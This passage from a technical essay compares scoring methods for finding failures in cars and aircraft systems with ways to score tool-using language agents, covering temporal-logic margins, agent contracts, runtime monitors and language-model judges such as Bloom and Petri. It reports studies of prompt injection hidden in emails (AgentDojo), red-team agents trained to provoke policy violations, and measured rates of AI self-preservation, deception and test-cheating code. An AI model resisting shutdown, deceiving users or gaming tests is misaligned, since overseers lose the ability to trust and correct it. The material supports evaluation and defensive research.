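- **Embedding** searches for a violation of "if ψ then φ". The score is the larger of −ρ(ψ) and ρ(φ), so it is negative only when the input obeys the constraint and the car breaks the rule.
- **The lexicographic method** puts the constraint first. It minimizes B⌈(B−1)T₁⌉ + (B−1)T₂, where T₁ measures how badly the input breaks the constraint, T₂ measures how far the car is from breaking the rule, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Both measures run from 0 to 1. With B = 10, any breach of the constraint costs at least 10 and the rule's term is at most 9, so every permitted input beats every forbidden one.
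- **The simulation-free variant** skips the simulation when an input breaks the constraint, since the pedal settings alone are enough to check it.

All three methods are sound, but none was best in every test. When pressing both pedals at once was forbidden, embedding found a violation of the speed limit in 18 of 30 attempts, the lexicographic method in 2 and the simulation-free variant in none. For a rule that the gear must rise when the speed rises by more than 30 in three seconds, embedding succeeded 8 times and the other two 16 times each. Embedding also brings back the scale problem, because it compares a margin measured on the pedals with one measured on the car's behavior.

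The benchmark documents specified no input constraints, so Zhang had to supply them. These methods can exclude only the unrealistic inputs that someone has thought to describe.

### Crashes that no system could avoid

Some failures that a search finds are possible but unlikely. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment. A search that controls the other traffic can almost always arrange a crash like this, so the paper's method looks for the most likely failure instead of the lowest robustness value.

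Adaptive stress testing treats the search as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing actions one after another to collect as much reward as possible. The search does the choosing, and the system under test is part of its environment. At each step, the search picks a disturbance x, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or another pilot's maneuver. The simulator then computes the next situation s, including the tested system's reaction. The reward is:

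| When | Reward |
|---|---|
| the run ends in a failure | R_E, a fixed bonus |
| the run ends without a failure | −d, where d is the miss distance |
| any earlier step | log p(x given s), the log of the disturbance's likelihood |

The miss distance serves the same purpose as the robustness value. The likelihood term penalizes far-fetched disturbances. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total ranks whole runs by how likely they are. For example, three disturbances with a probability of 1 in 10 each add up to a penalty of 6.9, while a single one-in-a-million disturbance has a penalty of 13.8. If the gap between R_E and −d is large enough, any failure scores higher than any pass, so once the search has found a failure, it can improve the score only by finding a more likely one.

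Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The prototype was compiled software whose internal state was inaccessible, so the search couldn't save a situation and return to it. Instead, it chose the seeds for the simulator's random numbers and returned to an earlier point by replaying the seeds that had led there. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

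The search found near collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft and 25 of 100 with three. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none. One of the three-aircraft failures exposed a flaw in how the systems coordinate. Each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three got the same instruction, so they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

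Other failures were less useful. In some, a pilot flew against the instruction before complying. In others, an aircraft suddenly accelerated towards another just as they were about to pass, leaving too little time for any instruction to help. Lee and colleagues think such behavior is even rarer than their model implies, because the simulator left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots more careful. The search returns the most likely failure it can find from each starting position, but from some positions even that failure is very unlikely.

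The search also needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario to calculate likelihoods, as Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) warn in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*. In one of their examples, a self-driving car approaches a crosswalk while the search controls the pedestrian and the car's sensor noise. If the run ends without a collision, the search receives a penalty that grows with the distance between the car and the pedestrian. This speeds up the search by favoring runs in which the pedestrian moves towards the car, but such runs can easily end in collisions that the car did not cause.

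Even an accurate likelihood doesn't measure blame. Drivers quite often run into the back of a car waiting at a red light, and the waiting car can do little to avoid the crash. A search for likely crashes may well return this one.

### Rewarding avoidable failures

One way to filter out unavoidable failures is to check whether another system would also have failed. Lee and colleagues built a version of their method that runs two simulators on the same random seeds, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, the older system it was designed to replace. The search receives a reward when one system fails and the other does not. From 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed. With the roles reversed, it found 39 in which only TCAS failed.

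If TCAS avoids a collision, that is good evidence that ACAS X could have avoided it too. It is not proof, because the same seeds can produce different pilot behavior once the two systems give different instructions. The comparison also misses any avoidable failure that both systems share.

Corso and colleagues later changed the reward to exclude crashes for which the tested car was not to blame. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, replaced the likelihood term with human judgments of danger. They tested a driving program on a simulated highway, where the search chose actions such as braking or changing lanes for the eight nearest vehicles. These choices depend on one another, so a realistic probability for each combination is hard to write down. People labeled recorded situations as dangerous or not, and a neural network learned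 to predict the labels. The reward for each step before the end of a run is

(1 − σ²)βμ + σ²h

where μ is the predicted probability of danger, σ² is the network's uncertainty, β is a scaling constant and h is the distance to the vehicle ahead. When the network is unsure, the reward relies more on the distance.

Du and Driggs-Campbell judged the resulting crashes by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for safe driving. In one of two test setups, the tested car broke these rules at a median of 32% of moments, up from 21% with a reward based on distance alone. The crashes therefore involved more misbehavior by the car itself, but this comparison doesn't show an improvement over the likelihood term. The labels also record danger rather than fault, and someone else can put a careful driver in danger.

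In all these cases the sign of the score was correct. The car did exceed 120 with both pedals down, and the aircraft did pass within 500 feet of each other. A sound score can still reward failures nobody wanted to find, because the engineers also cared about things the rule left out, such as how people use pedals and whether anyone could have prevented the crash. Each repair adds some of this missing knowledge as a constraint, a probability model or a set of human labels. The search can exploit mistakes in any of these, just as it can exploit a language-model judge.

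## What carries over when the trace is made of messages and tool calls?

A car's trace is a list of speeds and engine readings, so every predicate about it can compare numbers. Some parts of the robustness value require only a sequence of events, so they work just as well for a language agent. Other parts require a distance between traces, and there is often no obvious way to define one for messages and tool calls.

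### The operators and the sign of the score

"Always", "eventually" and "until" need moments that come in order, which a conversation has. The moments are positions in the trace rather than seconds, and the recursion stays the same. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write rules for agents in linear temporal logic on finite traces, a version for runs that end. One example forbids any refund before an approval.

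Rules about conversations often have no deadline, so a violation may not be certain until the run ends. If the agent must send a confirmation after each refund, a refund without one is not a violation while the agent can still send it. In ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues' system, such a rule stays pending during the conversation and fails if the conversation ends without the confirmation. A failure search scores finished runs, so it can use the rule's final value.

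The tester also has to decide what counts as one position in the trace. ContrAgent counts only the agent's own actions. It stores a tool's result with the call that produced it, and a customer's message does not advance the count, so "next" means the agent's next action.

Soundness also carries over, even if the tester scores every yes-or-no predicate as +1 when true and −1 when false.

The guarantee that small changes to a trace don't change the verdict is harder to keep, since it depends on a useful definition of "small". We can also infer little from it about similar scenarios unless they produce similar traces. Similar throttle settings plausibly do, but changing one word in a customer's message can lead an agent to call a different tool.

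### Three kinds of predicate

Numeric predicates compare a quantity with a limit. Xiao and colleagues include predicates on the number of calls to a tool, the value of an argument and the total number of tokens the agent has used. For these predicates, the margin is still a true distance from the limit. If the policy allows refunds of up to $42 and the agent proposes $50, the margin is −$8, and any proposal less than $8 away from $50 also breaks the rule.

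Symbolic predicates concern which tool the agent called, in what order, and whether two names or labels match. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) formalizes an airline policy with rules of this kind. One rule requires the agent to check, before it cancels a reservation, that the passenger hasn't already flown part of it. Another requires the amount of a refund to come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation. An agent that makes up the amount breaks this rule even if the guess is correct, so the difference in dollars between the refund and the correct amount can't serve as the margin.

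Semantic predicates, such as whether the agent misled the customer, concern what a text means. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) puts rules about meaning in a separate class, which its monitors can't check. ContrAgent has the same limit. On a benchmark of 571 recorded agent runs, it detected 87% of the unsafe ones, and Xiao and colleagues describe the ones it missed as semantic.

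The share of rules that ordinary code can check varies with the application. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 rules for a flight-booking agent. Code could check 16 of them, and a language-model judge initially checked the other four. One of those four requires the agent to obtain explicit confirmation before changing a booking, and another forbids it from revealing internal pricing.

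### Scoring the refund agent

The refund agent has one rule of each kind. In the earlier trace, it checked identity at turn 3, paid $180 at turn 5 and got a score of 4 from the judge, where 7 or more is a failure. If the judge gives only whole-number scores, subtracting the score from a limit of 6.5 gives a positive number for every pass and a negative number for every failure.

| Rule | Kind | Calculation | Margin |
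|---|---|---|---|
| R1, identity first | symbolic | 5 − 3 | 2 turns |
| R2, at most $200 | numeric | 200 − 180 | 20 dollars |
| R3, no misleading | semantic | 6.5 − 4 | 2.5 rubric points |

The agent must obey all three rules, so the score of the trace is the smallest margin, 2. Suppose a more insistent customer gets a refund of $198. The margin of R2 falls from $20 to $2, but the score is still 2, so it doesn't reflect that the search has found a scenario closer to breaking R2.

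The same masking occurs with speed and engine revs, but it is harder to fix by rescaling here. An engineer can divide a speed margin by the speed limit, but R1 has no limit to divide by. The number of turns also depends on how the tester records the trace. If turn 4 was a message from the customer, ContrAgent's way of counting puts the refund one action after the identity check, so the score would be 1 even though the conversation is the same.

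### Is a two-turn gap a margin?

The gap between the identity check and the payment fits Donzé and Maler's formal definition of a margin in time. But an agent that checks identity at turn 3 and pays at turn 30 is no safer than one that checks at turn 3 and pays at turn 5, since the customer may just have talked for longer.

The gap is also a poor guide for a search. A car has to pass through 119 on its way to 121, so a run that reaches 119 is a step towards a violation. An agent can go from checking identity early to not checking at all, and it is more likely to do that than to check later and later first. This might happen because the customer claims that a colleague has already done the check. A search that minimizes the gap would collect conversations in which the agent checks identity immediately before paying, which may be what the owner wants.

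When a rule sets a time limit, the time between two events can be measured against it to give a margin. Kekatos and colleagues give the example of consent that must be no more than 24 hours old. An agent that acts on consent from 23 hours ago has a margin of one hour, and a search can try to delay the action past the limit.

Even a numeric margin can mean less for an agent than for a car, because it correctly describes the trace but doesn't show how firmly the agent holds to the rule. Under a $200 limit, a $199 refund has a margin of only $1, but the agent may have applied the limit perfectly to an order worth $199. An agent that hesitates before paying $150 to a customer who demands $400 may be closer to a failure, although its margin is $50.

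### Substitutes for a missing distance

One candidate for symbolic rules is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence of tool calls into another. The margin of a trace would be its distance from the nearest trace with the opposite verdict, which is the idea behind Fainekos and Pappas's definition for signals.

For R1, this margin adds no information beyond the verdict. Inserting a refund at the start of any trace that obeys the rule makes the agent pay before it has checked anyone's identity, so the margin is always +1. Any trace that breaks the rule can be repaired by inserting an identity check at the start, so the margin of a violation is always −1.

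Edit distance is more informative when a failure needs several events. Suppose the failure is that the agent refunds an order, reopens it and refunds it again. A trace with one refund and no reopening is two insertions away. A trace in which the agent has also reopened the order is one insertion away, so a search can continue from it. Counting insertions treats the reopening and the second refund as equally large steps, although the agent may often reopen orders and almost never refund one twice. The tester could give the reopening a weight of 1 and the second refund a weight of 5, which would change the two distances to 6 and 5, but the distances would then depend on the tester's guess about which step is difficult.

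Shaull Almagor, Udi Boker and Orna Kupferman took a different approach with LTL[F], a logic that gives each formula a quality between 0 and 1. The basic statements are still true or false, but whoever writes a rule can combine them using functions from a chosen set F, such as weighted averages.

Suppose the refund agent should confirm both an email address and a postcode, and the owner gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3. An agent that confirms only the email before paying scores 0.7, one that confirms only the postcode scores 0.3, and one that confirms neither scores 0. The owner still has to choose which scores count as failures. If scores below 0.5 count as failures, an agent that confirms only the email passes, but it is a near miss that a search can follow up.

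R1 now has four levels instead of two, but the weights come from the owner's judgment of what matters, not from measurements of the agent. An agent that skips the postcode when a customer is in a hurry may or may not be more likely to skip the email too.

Researchers who test ordinary software with search algorithms have met the same difficulty. They often want an input that makes a program take a particular branch, so they score each attempt by its branch distance, which measures how far the branch's condition was from being true. For example, a payment tool might refuse refunds over $200. For whole-dollar amounts, the distance to the refusal branch is 200 − amount + 1, or 0 once the amount exceeds $200. A $180 request scores 21 and a $198 request scores 3.

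Now suppose the programmer stores the result of the comparison in a true-or-false variable called "too_large" and then writes "if too_large, refuse". The program behaves as before, but the distance is 1 for both requests because the variable is false in both. Software testers call this the flag problem. One fix is to rewrite the program so that the branch tests the original comparison again.

"Identity checked" is a flag of this kind, and a tester can sometimes replace it with the comparison that sets it. If the identity tool accepts a customer when at least two details match, a caller with one match has a distance of 1 and a caller with none has a distance of 2. These distances could help a search find weaknesses in the tool, but they don't help with the model's decision to call it, because that decision isn't a comparison in a line of code.

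The nearest equivalent is the probability the model assigns to each possible next call. Commercial providers do not reveal the probabilities of all possible next tokens, as Kamath and colleagues point out, so an outside tester may have to estimate a call's probability by running the same scenario many times.

Sorokin and colleagues already combine several kinds of distance in one score. When STELLAR tests a restaurant assistant, it compares the request with the recommended venue:

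- For values with an order, such as ratings, it uses a scaled numerical distance.
- For categories, it checks for an exact match.
- For free text, it compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text's meaning.

The type of venue has a weight of 2 and every other requirement has a weight of 1. Suppose a driver asks for an Italian restaurant rated 4. The possible ratings are 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, and each step away from the requested rating lowers the rating score by 0.25. Cuisine is treated as a category, so it either matches or doesn't. After dividing by the total weight of 4, an Italian restaurant rated 3.5 scores 3.75/4, or about 0.94, and a Chinese restaurant rated 4 scores 3/4, or 0.75.

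STELLAR counts a score below 0.75 as a failure, so the Chinese restaurant would narrowly pass on this measure. Yet Sorokin and colleagues give a Chinese restaurant in place of an Italian one as an example of a failure. A combined distance can be smooth enough to search and still score a violation as a pass.

### When the same scenario gives different traces

The calculations above score a single trace. Because a language agent's responses vary between runs, the tester has to score a distribution of traces for each scenario. Averaging the margins of these traces can mislead a search. In the example below, the agent refunds $150 in all ten runs of scenario A. In scenario B, it refunds $100 nine times and $260 once.

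| Measure | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| average margin under the $200 limit | +50 | +84 |
| lowest margin | +50 | −60 |
| share of runs that fail | 0% | 10% |

A search that minimizes the average would select scenario A, which never failed. Using the lowest margin or the share of failures would select scenario B, but only with enough runs. If scenario B fails one time in ten, ten runs will miss the failure 35% of the time. With much rarer failures, the measured share would be 0% for almost every scenario.

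*AgentAssay* (2026) describes a test based on repeated runs. The agent passes if the lower end of a confidence interval for its pass rate reaches a chosen threshold. With a standard exact one-sided bound at 95% confidence, an agent needs 59 successes in a row to meet a 95% threshold and 2,995 to meet a 99.9% threshold.

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can state such requirements inside a formula. For example, P≤0.01[F bad] means that the probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most 1%. To check the formula, an engineer needs a Markov chain, a model with a list of states and a fixed probability for each step from one state to another.

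Suppose that when a customer asks for a refund, the agent checks their identity with probability 0.95, pays without checking with probability 0.01, and otherwise asks a question that leads back to the same point. If q is the probability of eventually paying without a check, then q = 0.01 + 0.04q, so q = 0.01/0.96, or about 1.04%. The agent therefore breaks the 1% limit. The formula evaluates only to "false", but the calculation also gives a margin of about −0.04 percentage points.

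In a Markov chain, the next step depends only on the current state. A language agent's next step can depend on the whole conversation, so a chain with a handful of states is a rough approximation. According to *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026), the Pro2Guard system still learns the probabilities for such a chain from recorded runs and uses them to anticipate violations.

### Agent Behavioral Contracts

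Bhardwaj's own proposal sets requirements on probabilities without using a Markov chain. Its contracts list preconditions, conditions that must hold throughout the conversation, limits on things like tool use and spending, and recovery actions. Every rule except the preconditions is either hard or soft. Violating a hard rule even once breaks the contract, but violating a soft rule is acceptable if the agent recovers quickly enough.

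Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, give the complete definition. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies a contract if both of these statements are true whenever the preconditions hold:

1. With probability at least p, every hard rule holds at every turn.
2. With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules that hold falls below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k turns.

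For the refund agent, R1 and R2 could be hard rules, and the owner could add five soft rules about tone and clarity. With p = 0.99, δ = 0.2 and k = 2, a turn that satisfies four of the five soft rules is acceptable, because 4/5 = 0.8. If a turn satisfies only three, the agent has two more turns to get back to four. The agent has to meet this soft-rule standard in at least 99% of conversations, and obey both hard rules throughout in at least 99%.

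The share of rules that hold does not measure the margin by which each rule holds or fails. If the agent checked the customer's identity first, refunds of $15 and $199 both leave the share of hard rules that hold at 1, while refunds of $201 and $5,000 both reduce it to 1/2. The share can distinguish one violation from several, but it gives a search no guidance until the first rule breaks.

The contract framework also defines a drift score, which can change before any rule breaks. By default, 60% of the score measures how far the agent falls short of full compliance. The other 40% is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the frequencies of the agent's recent actions and those in a reference session that obeyed the contract. The divergence is 0 when the frequencies are the same and 1 when the two have no actions in common.

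Suppose identity checks and refunds were equally common in the reference session, but the agent's recent actions were all refunds. The divergence is about 0.31, so if no rule is broken, the drift score is 0.4 × 0.31, or about 0.12. But unusual behavior is not necessarily close to a violation, since one identity check may legitimately cover several refunds to the same customer.

Failure probabilities are also hard to combine when two agents work together. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. If each agent fails in 10% of tasks, both would fail in 1% if their failures were independent, but in about 9.5% with this much overlap. An owner who adds a second agent to approve refunds could therefore underestimate how often both fail by multiplying their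 failure rates, especially if they run on the same model.

### What rule languages for agents return

Most formal rule languages for agents are used to block bad actions as they happen. A pass-or-fail verdict is enough for that, because the software has to either execute a tool call or refuse it.

Agent-C, a system by Kamath and colleagues, translates rules about the order and content of tool calls into logical formulas. It checks each proposed call with a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true. The solver returns only yes or no, so it doesn't measure how close a call is to the line between following and breaking the rules. If the call would break a rule, the model has to generate another call. In tests on customer-service tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 100% of runs with Agent-C, up from 77.4% without it.

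Soteria also checks the agent's plan before the agent calls any tool. One example allows a cancellation only within 24 hours of booking, so the plan rules out cancelling a booking that is 26 hours old. The program calculates the booking's age but uses only the result of comparing it with the 24-hour limit.

ContrAgent distinguishes three states: a rule has been broken, it is inapplicable because the agent's environment did not behave as the rule assumes, or neither has happened yet. These states don't measure how close the agent came to breaking a rule, or by how much it broke it. With a limit of $42, proposed refunds of $43 and $5,000 get the same result.

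A verdict also doesn't show how serious a violation is. Xiao and colleagues checked recorded runs from τ²-bench in which agents achieved the expected outcome. In 97–99% of these runs with Claude 3.7, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same turn, which the policies forbid. A verdict counts this the same as an unauthorized payment.

Kekatos and colleagues used an existing program, MonPoly, to check recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails and other tool results. Their five general rules require approval or confirmation before risky actions such as deleting data or sending money. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks and 29.3% of the harmless runs.

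The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules could only detect risky types of action. They also contained no timestamps, which made it impossible to calculate a margin for a rule with a time limit. The "earliest-warning margin" that the study reports is the number of tool calls between the first alarm and the final harmful call. It doesn't measure how close a run without an alarm came to triggering one.

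Other recent proposals follow the same pattern. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a run either passes its contract or fails. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a system that blocks calls violating a manual and advises the agent what to do next. Dantas and colleagues define the safety of an agent's plan as a formula that the plan either satisfies or doesn't.

| System | Example of a rule | Result | Number a tester could recover |
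|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | refund only to the original payment method or a gift card | compliant or not | none |
| Soteria | cancel only within 24 hours of booking | allow or block | hours left |
| ContrAgent | refund at most $42 | one of three states | dollars left |
| MonPoly | act only on consent from the past 24 hours | alarm or not | hours left, if the trace has timestamps |
| Agent Behavioral Contracts | any set of hard and soft rules | share of rules that hold, drift score | margins of the numeric rules |

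Adding a margin to numeric rules would take little work, because the software already reads the amount and the limit. Rules such as the one about payment methods would still need one of the substitutes above.

### Signal temporal logic on a model's confidence

*Confidence over Time* (Mao, Venkat and colleagues, 2026) applies the robustness value directly to a language model's output. It divides the model's written reasoning into steps and averages the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens in each step. This gives one number per step, and signal temporal logic can handle the list of numbers as it would a list of speeds.

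Suppose three steps have average probabilities of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.65. Under the formula "confidence is always at least 0.6", the robustness value is 0.05, the smallest margin above the threshold. Mao and colleagues search for formulas that separate correct answers from incorrect ones. They then estimate the probability that an answer is correct from its robustness value r as 1/(1 + e^−(αr+β)), where α and β are learned from examples. The patterns that indicated wrong answers were similar across kinds of task, while those that indicated right answers were more specific to each task. The best thresholds also varied from question to question.

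This method measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, not whether an agent follows rules. An agent can be highly confident while sending a refund to the wrong account. The work still shows that the formulas and the recursion can be used unchanged once a language model supplies a numerical signal.

### The closest existing search

As of December 2026, no published system appears to run a robustness-guided search on a tool-using language agent. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues instead use a language model to search for failures in a car or another machine. STELLAR searches with graded scores, but they come from judges and the distances described above, not from temporal formulas.

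The nearest equivalent is PROBE, in which Mishra and colleagues train a small language model to play a customer and provoke violations by the flight-booking agent. The check for each of the 20 rules returns 0 or 1. The reward for a violation depends on its severity, from 0.5 to 4. The customer model gets full credit for the first violation of a rule in a conversation, half for the second and none after that. A novelty bonus favors rules that the agent has rarely broken.

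The customer model also earns rewards before the agent breaks any rule. It gets 0.03 when the conversation supplies details such as a date, 0.08 when the agent first searches for flights, and 0.25 to 0.30 when the agent first reaches a stage such as booking or cancellation. Software testers use a similar measure, called the approach level, alongside branch distance. It counts how many decisions still separate a run from the target branch. Both measures reward a search for reaching a place where a failure could happen, but they don't show how close the program or agent then came to failing.

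The best-trained customer models broke 12 of the 20 rules, compared with 7 for a larger model without this training. But over 90% of the agent's tool calls were still searches for flights, and it almost never booked one. In one conversation, the customer model repeatedly asked for eight seats to test the passenger limit, and the agent never called the booking tool. The number of passengers has a natural margin, but it couldn't be calculated here without a booking.

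## How do language-model judges put a number on behavior?

A program can subtract a refund from a limit, but it can't calculate how badly an agent misled a customer. To get a number for R3, the tester describes several numbered levels of misleading behavior, and the judge picks the one that best fits the trace. A search can use this number like a margin, although a one-point difference has no fixed meaning.

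### From a description to a score

A rubric starts from a description that someone could check against a trace. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the manual for a current testing tool, recommends explaining what an evaluator would actually observe and under which conditions the behavior counts. "Do not mislead the customer" does neither. The rubric then ties numbers to behavior through anchors, which are descriptions or sample traces that show what a given score means. A short rubric for R3 might use these:

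| Score | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | The agent describes the policy accurately and mentions every option that applies. |
| 3–4 | The agent leaves out or blurs a detail that doesn't affect the customer's options. |
| 5–6 | The agent leaves out an option, and the customer could draw the wrong conclusion. |
| 7–8 | The agent states something false about the customer's options. |
| 9–10 | The agent repeats a false statement after the customer questions it. |

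The judge receives the rubric and the trace, explains which parts of the trace matter and gives a score. The tester's threshold of 7 turns the score into a verdict.

Suppose the shop's policy lets customers with damaged goods choose between a card refund and store credit. A customer reports a broken lamp, and the agent offers store credit. The customer replies, "If that's the only option, I'll take it," and the agent issues the credit. The agent said nothing false but left out an option, so a judge that follows the rubric should give it a 5 or 6, a passing score.

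If the anchor for 7–8 is instead "The agent leaves the customer with a false belief about their options," the same trace scores 7 or 8 and fails, because the customer's reply shows such a belief and the agent didn't correct it. Both wordings are reasonable readings of "mislead", and the owner may not notice they differ until a trace like this one turns up.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models favor their own work when they are supposed to be impartial. The researchers told the judge to count every choice of the model's own option, whatever reason the model gave. Without that instruction, the judge could excuse a model that defended its choice well.

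One score can also be a fluke, so testers can have the judge reread the trace, or they can rerun the whole scenario. If five runs of a scenario score 2, 2, 3, 2 and 8, the mean is 3.4, the median is 2 and the maximum is 8. Meridian Labs' software reports the mean unless the tester chooses otherwise, which here would hide the failure in the run that scored 8.

### Bloom

Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, measures how often a model shows one behavior that a researcher has described. Language models carry out all four stages:

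1. **Understanding.** A model reads the description and any sample traces, and explains how the behavior might appear and why it matters.
2. **Ideation.** A model writes scenarios meant to bring out the behavior, each with a situation, a simulated user and instructions for the target.
3. **Rollout.** A model plays the user and makes up the tool results while the target responds. The conversation ends at a turn limit or once the behavior has appeared.
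4. **Judgment.** A judge scores each trace from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behavior. It can also score other qualities, such as how realistic the scenario was. Another model then summarizes the whole set.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of traces that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues measured it for 16 models and four behaviors, using three sets of 100 traces for each pairing of model and behavior. One behavior was self-preservation, in which a model resists being shut down or replaced. Anthropic's chart of the results shows a self-preservation rate of 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 85% for the older Claude Opus 4.1. Bloom writes its scenarios to provoke the behavior, so these rates don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

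To check that Bloom can tell models apart, Gupta and colleagues used instructions hidden from the judge to give models ten odd habits, such as flattering the user or defending the dignity of inanimate objects. Bloom compared each altered model with the ordinary one on 50 traces per version, repeated three times, and distinguished nine of the ten pairs. The elicitation rate rose from near 0% to about 70% for defending objects, and from about 39% to about 87% for writing code that passes software tests by cheating. Bloom didn't separate the pair for self-promotion, and the researchers found from reading the traces that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one.

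This is good evidence that the judge recognizes obvious behavior, but weaker evidence about borderline cases, because the researchers gave the altered models the same description of the behavior that Bloom was testing for.

Gupta and colleagues also hand-scored 40 traces covering 12 behaviors and had 11 judge models score the same traces. They compared the scores using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two scorers put the traces in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The table shows six of the judges.

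| Judge | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 |
| o4-mini | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.23 |

The top two judges had an advantage because the researchers had refined the judging instructions by studying those models' mistakes. With only 40 traces, the 95% confidence interval around 0.86 is also wide, from roughly 0.7 to 0.9.

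Opus 4.1 and the human scorers agreed most consistently on low (1–3) and high (7–10) scores. Gupta and colleagues care most about these ranges because they use the score mainly to decide whether the behavior is present. But the threshold for that decision lies at the edge of the middle range, where agreement was weaker. Correlation also doesn't show whether a judge consistently scores too high. If a judge scored every trace one point higher than people did, the correlation would still be 1, but every trace that people scored 6 would count as a failure.

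The judges also differed in consistency. When each judge scored the same traces five times, the Claude models almost never changed their scores. GPT-5's scores varied much more, especially for traces with high average scores. A consistent judge can still make the same mistake every time.

### Petri

Bloom measures one behavior across many scenarios, while Petri, which Anthropic released two months earlier, checks each conversation for many behaviors. In Petri, an auditor model follows a short instruction, such as one describing a user in a manic episode. It plays the user and makes up the tools and their results, and it can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge then scores the conversation on separate dimensions, such as deceiving the user, sycophancy and encouraging delusions.

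Anthropic reported the first results on scales from 0 to 1, and called reducing behavior to such metrics "inherently reductive". Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average for deceiving the user, at about 0.07, which is not the share of users it deceived. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that the absolute values depend on how many scenarios give a model the chance to misbehave, which is largely arbitrary. For example, a model that scores 0.7 in 10 scenarios and 0 in another 90 averages 0.07. Adding 100 scenarios where deception can't arise would halve that average without any change in the model.

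Petri 2.0 ran each model through 181 scenarios with two auditors, and three judges from different companies scored every trace. Averaging over several judges makes the result depend less on any one judge's quirks.

Petri is now in its third version. Anthropic handed the tool to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, in May 2026 (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026). According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the judge now scores 38 built-in dimensions from 1 to 10 and cites the messages that support its scores. Some dimensions rate the test itself, such as whether the auditor set up a coherent scenario and whether the target realized it was being tested. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* recommends checking these first, because a high score for bad behavior may come from a flawed test.

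Anthropic integrated Bloom into Petri, so Bloom now generates the scenarios and a rubric, and Petri's auditor and judge do the rest. The rubric describes four bands of scores: 1–2, 3–4, 5–7 and 8–10. A tester who keeps the original threshold of 7 therefore treats a 6 and a 7 differently, even though the rubric gives them the same description.

### What the score lacks

The robustness value of R2 is in dollars, so a drop from $40 to $20 is the same size as a drop from $20 to $0. A rubric only ranks behavior. In the R3 rubric, going from 2 to 4 means leaving out a harmless detail, while going from 6 to 8 means telling the customer something false. Averaging the scores treats these two steps as equal. A judge that compares two traces directly avoids this problem. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) found such comparisons harder to exploit than single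 scores when training an auditor.

The sign of the margin, 6.5 minus the judge's score, is also less reliable than it looks. It reflects one reading of the trace, and the judge may score the same trace differently on another reading and reverse the verdict. The owner may also disagree with the judge. RAND reports normalized average errors of 9 to 25 percentage points for automatic rubric graders. On a scale from 1 to 10, errors of that relative size would be about one or two points, enough to turn a 6 into a failure.

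A speed margin of 8 guarantees that any smaller change in speed won't change the verdict, but a judge's score of 4 gives no such guarantee for changes to the agent's wording. The verdict can change even when the trace stays the same, as Liao, Nadeem and colleagues found in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. In one of their examples, an AI told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and didn't suggest asking a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked the response against only a rule prohibiting regulated advice, but found none when it checked the response against OpenAI's full Model Spec, which contains the same rule.

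In every model that Liao and colleagues tested, the inconsistency grew with the number of rules, and it almost always made the judge more lenient. Clearer rules and further training reliably helped, but asking the judge to reason in a structured way did not. The study looked at verdicts, but scores on many dimensions could suffer from the same problem, so it seems prudent to judge R3 on its own.

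Finally, two judges can rank the same traces quite differently, whereas two programs that implement the same definition compute the same robustness value. Scores also depend on which model plays the user in the conversation. One of Bloom's altered models became steadily more cheerful as a conversation went on. With most models playing the user, its score differed from the ordinary model's by about six points, but with GPT-5 the difference was only one point.

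Meridian Labs advises testers to look at differences between runs rather than absolute scores, and to rerun both sides of a comparison if they change the rubric. Testers can also rescore old traces with a second judge without running the target again. Rankings can also be unstable. When Gupta and colleagues varied how much the evaluating model reasoned, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased towards itself, but the other three Claude models shifted considerably.

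### Why the middle of the scale is hard to climb

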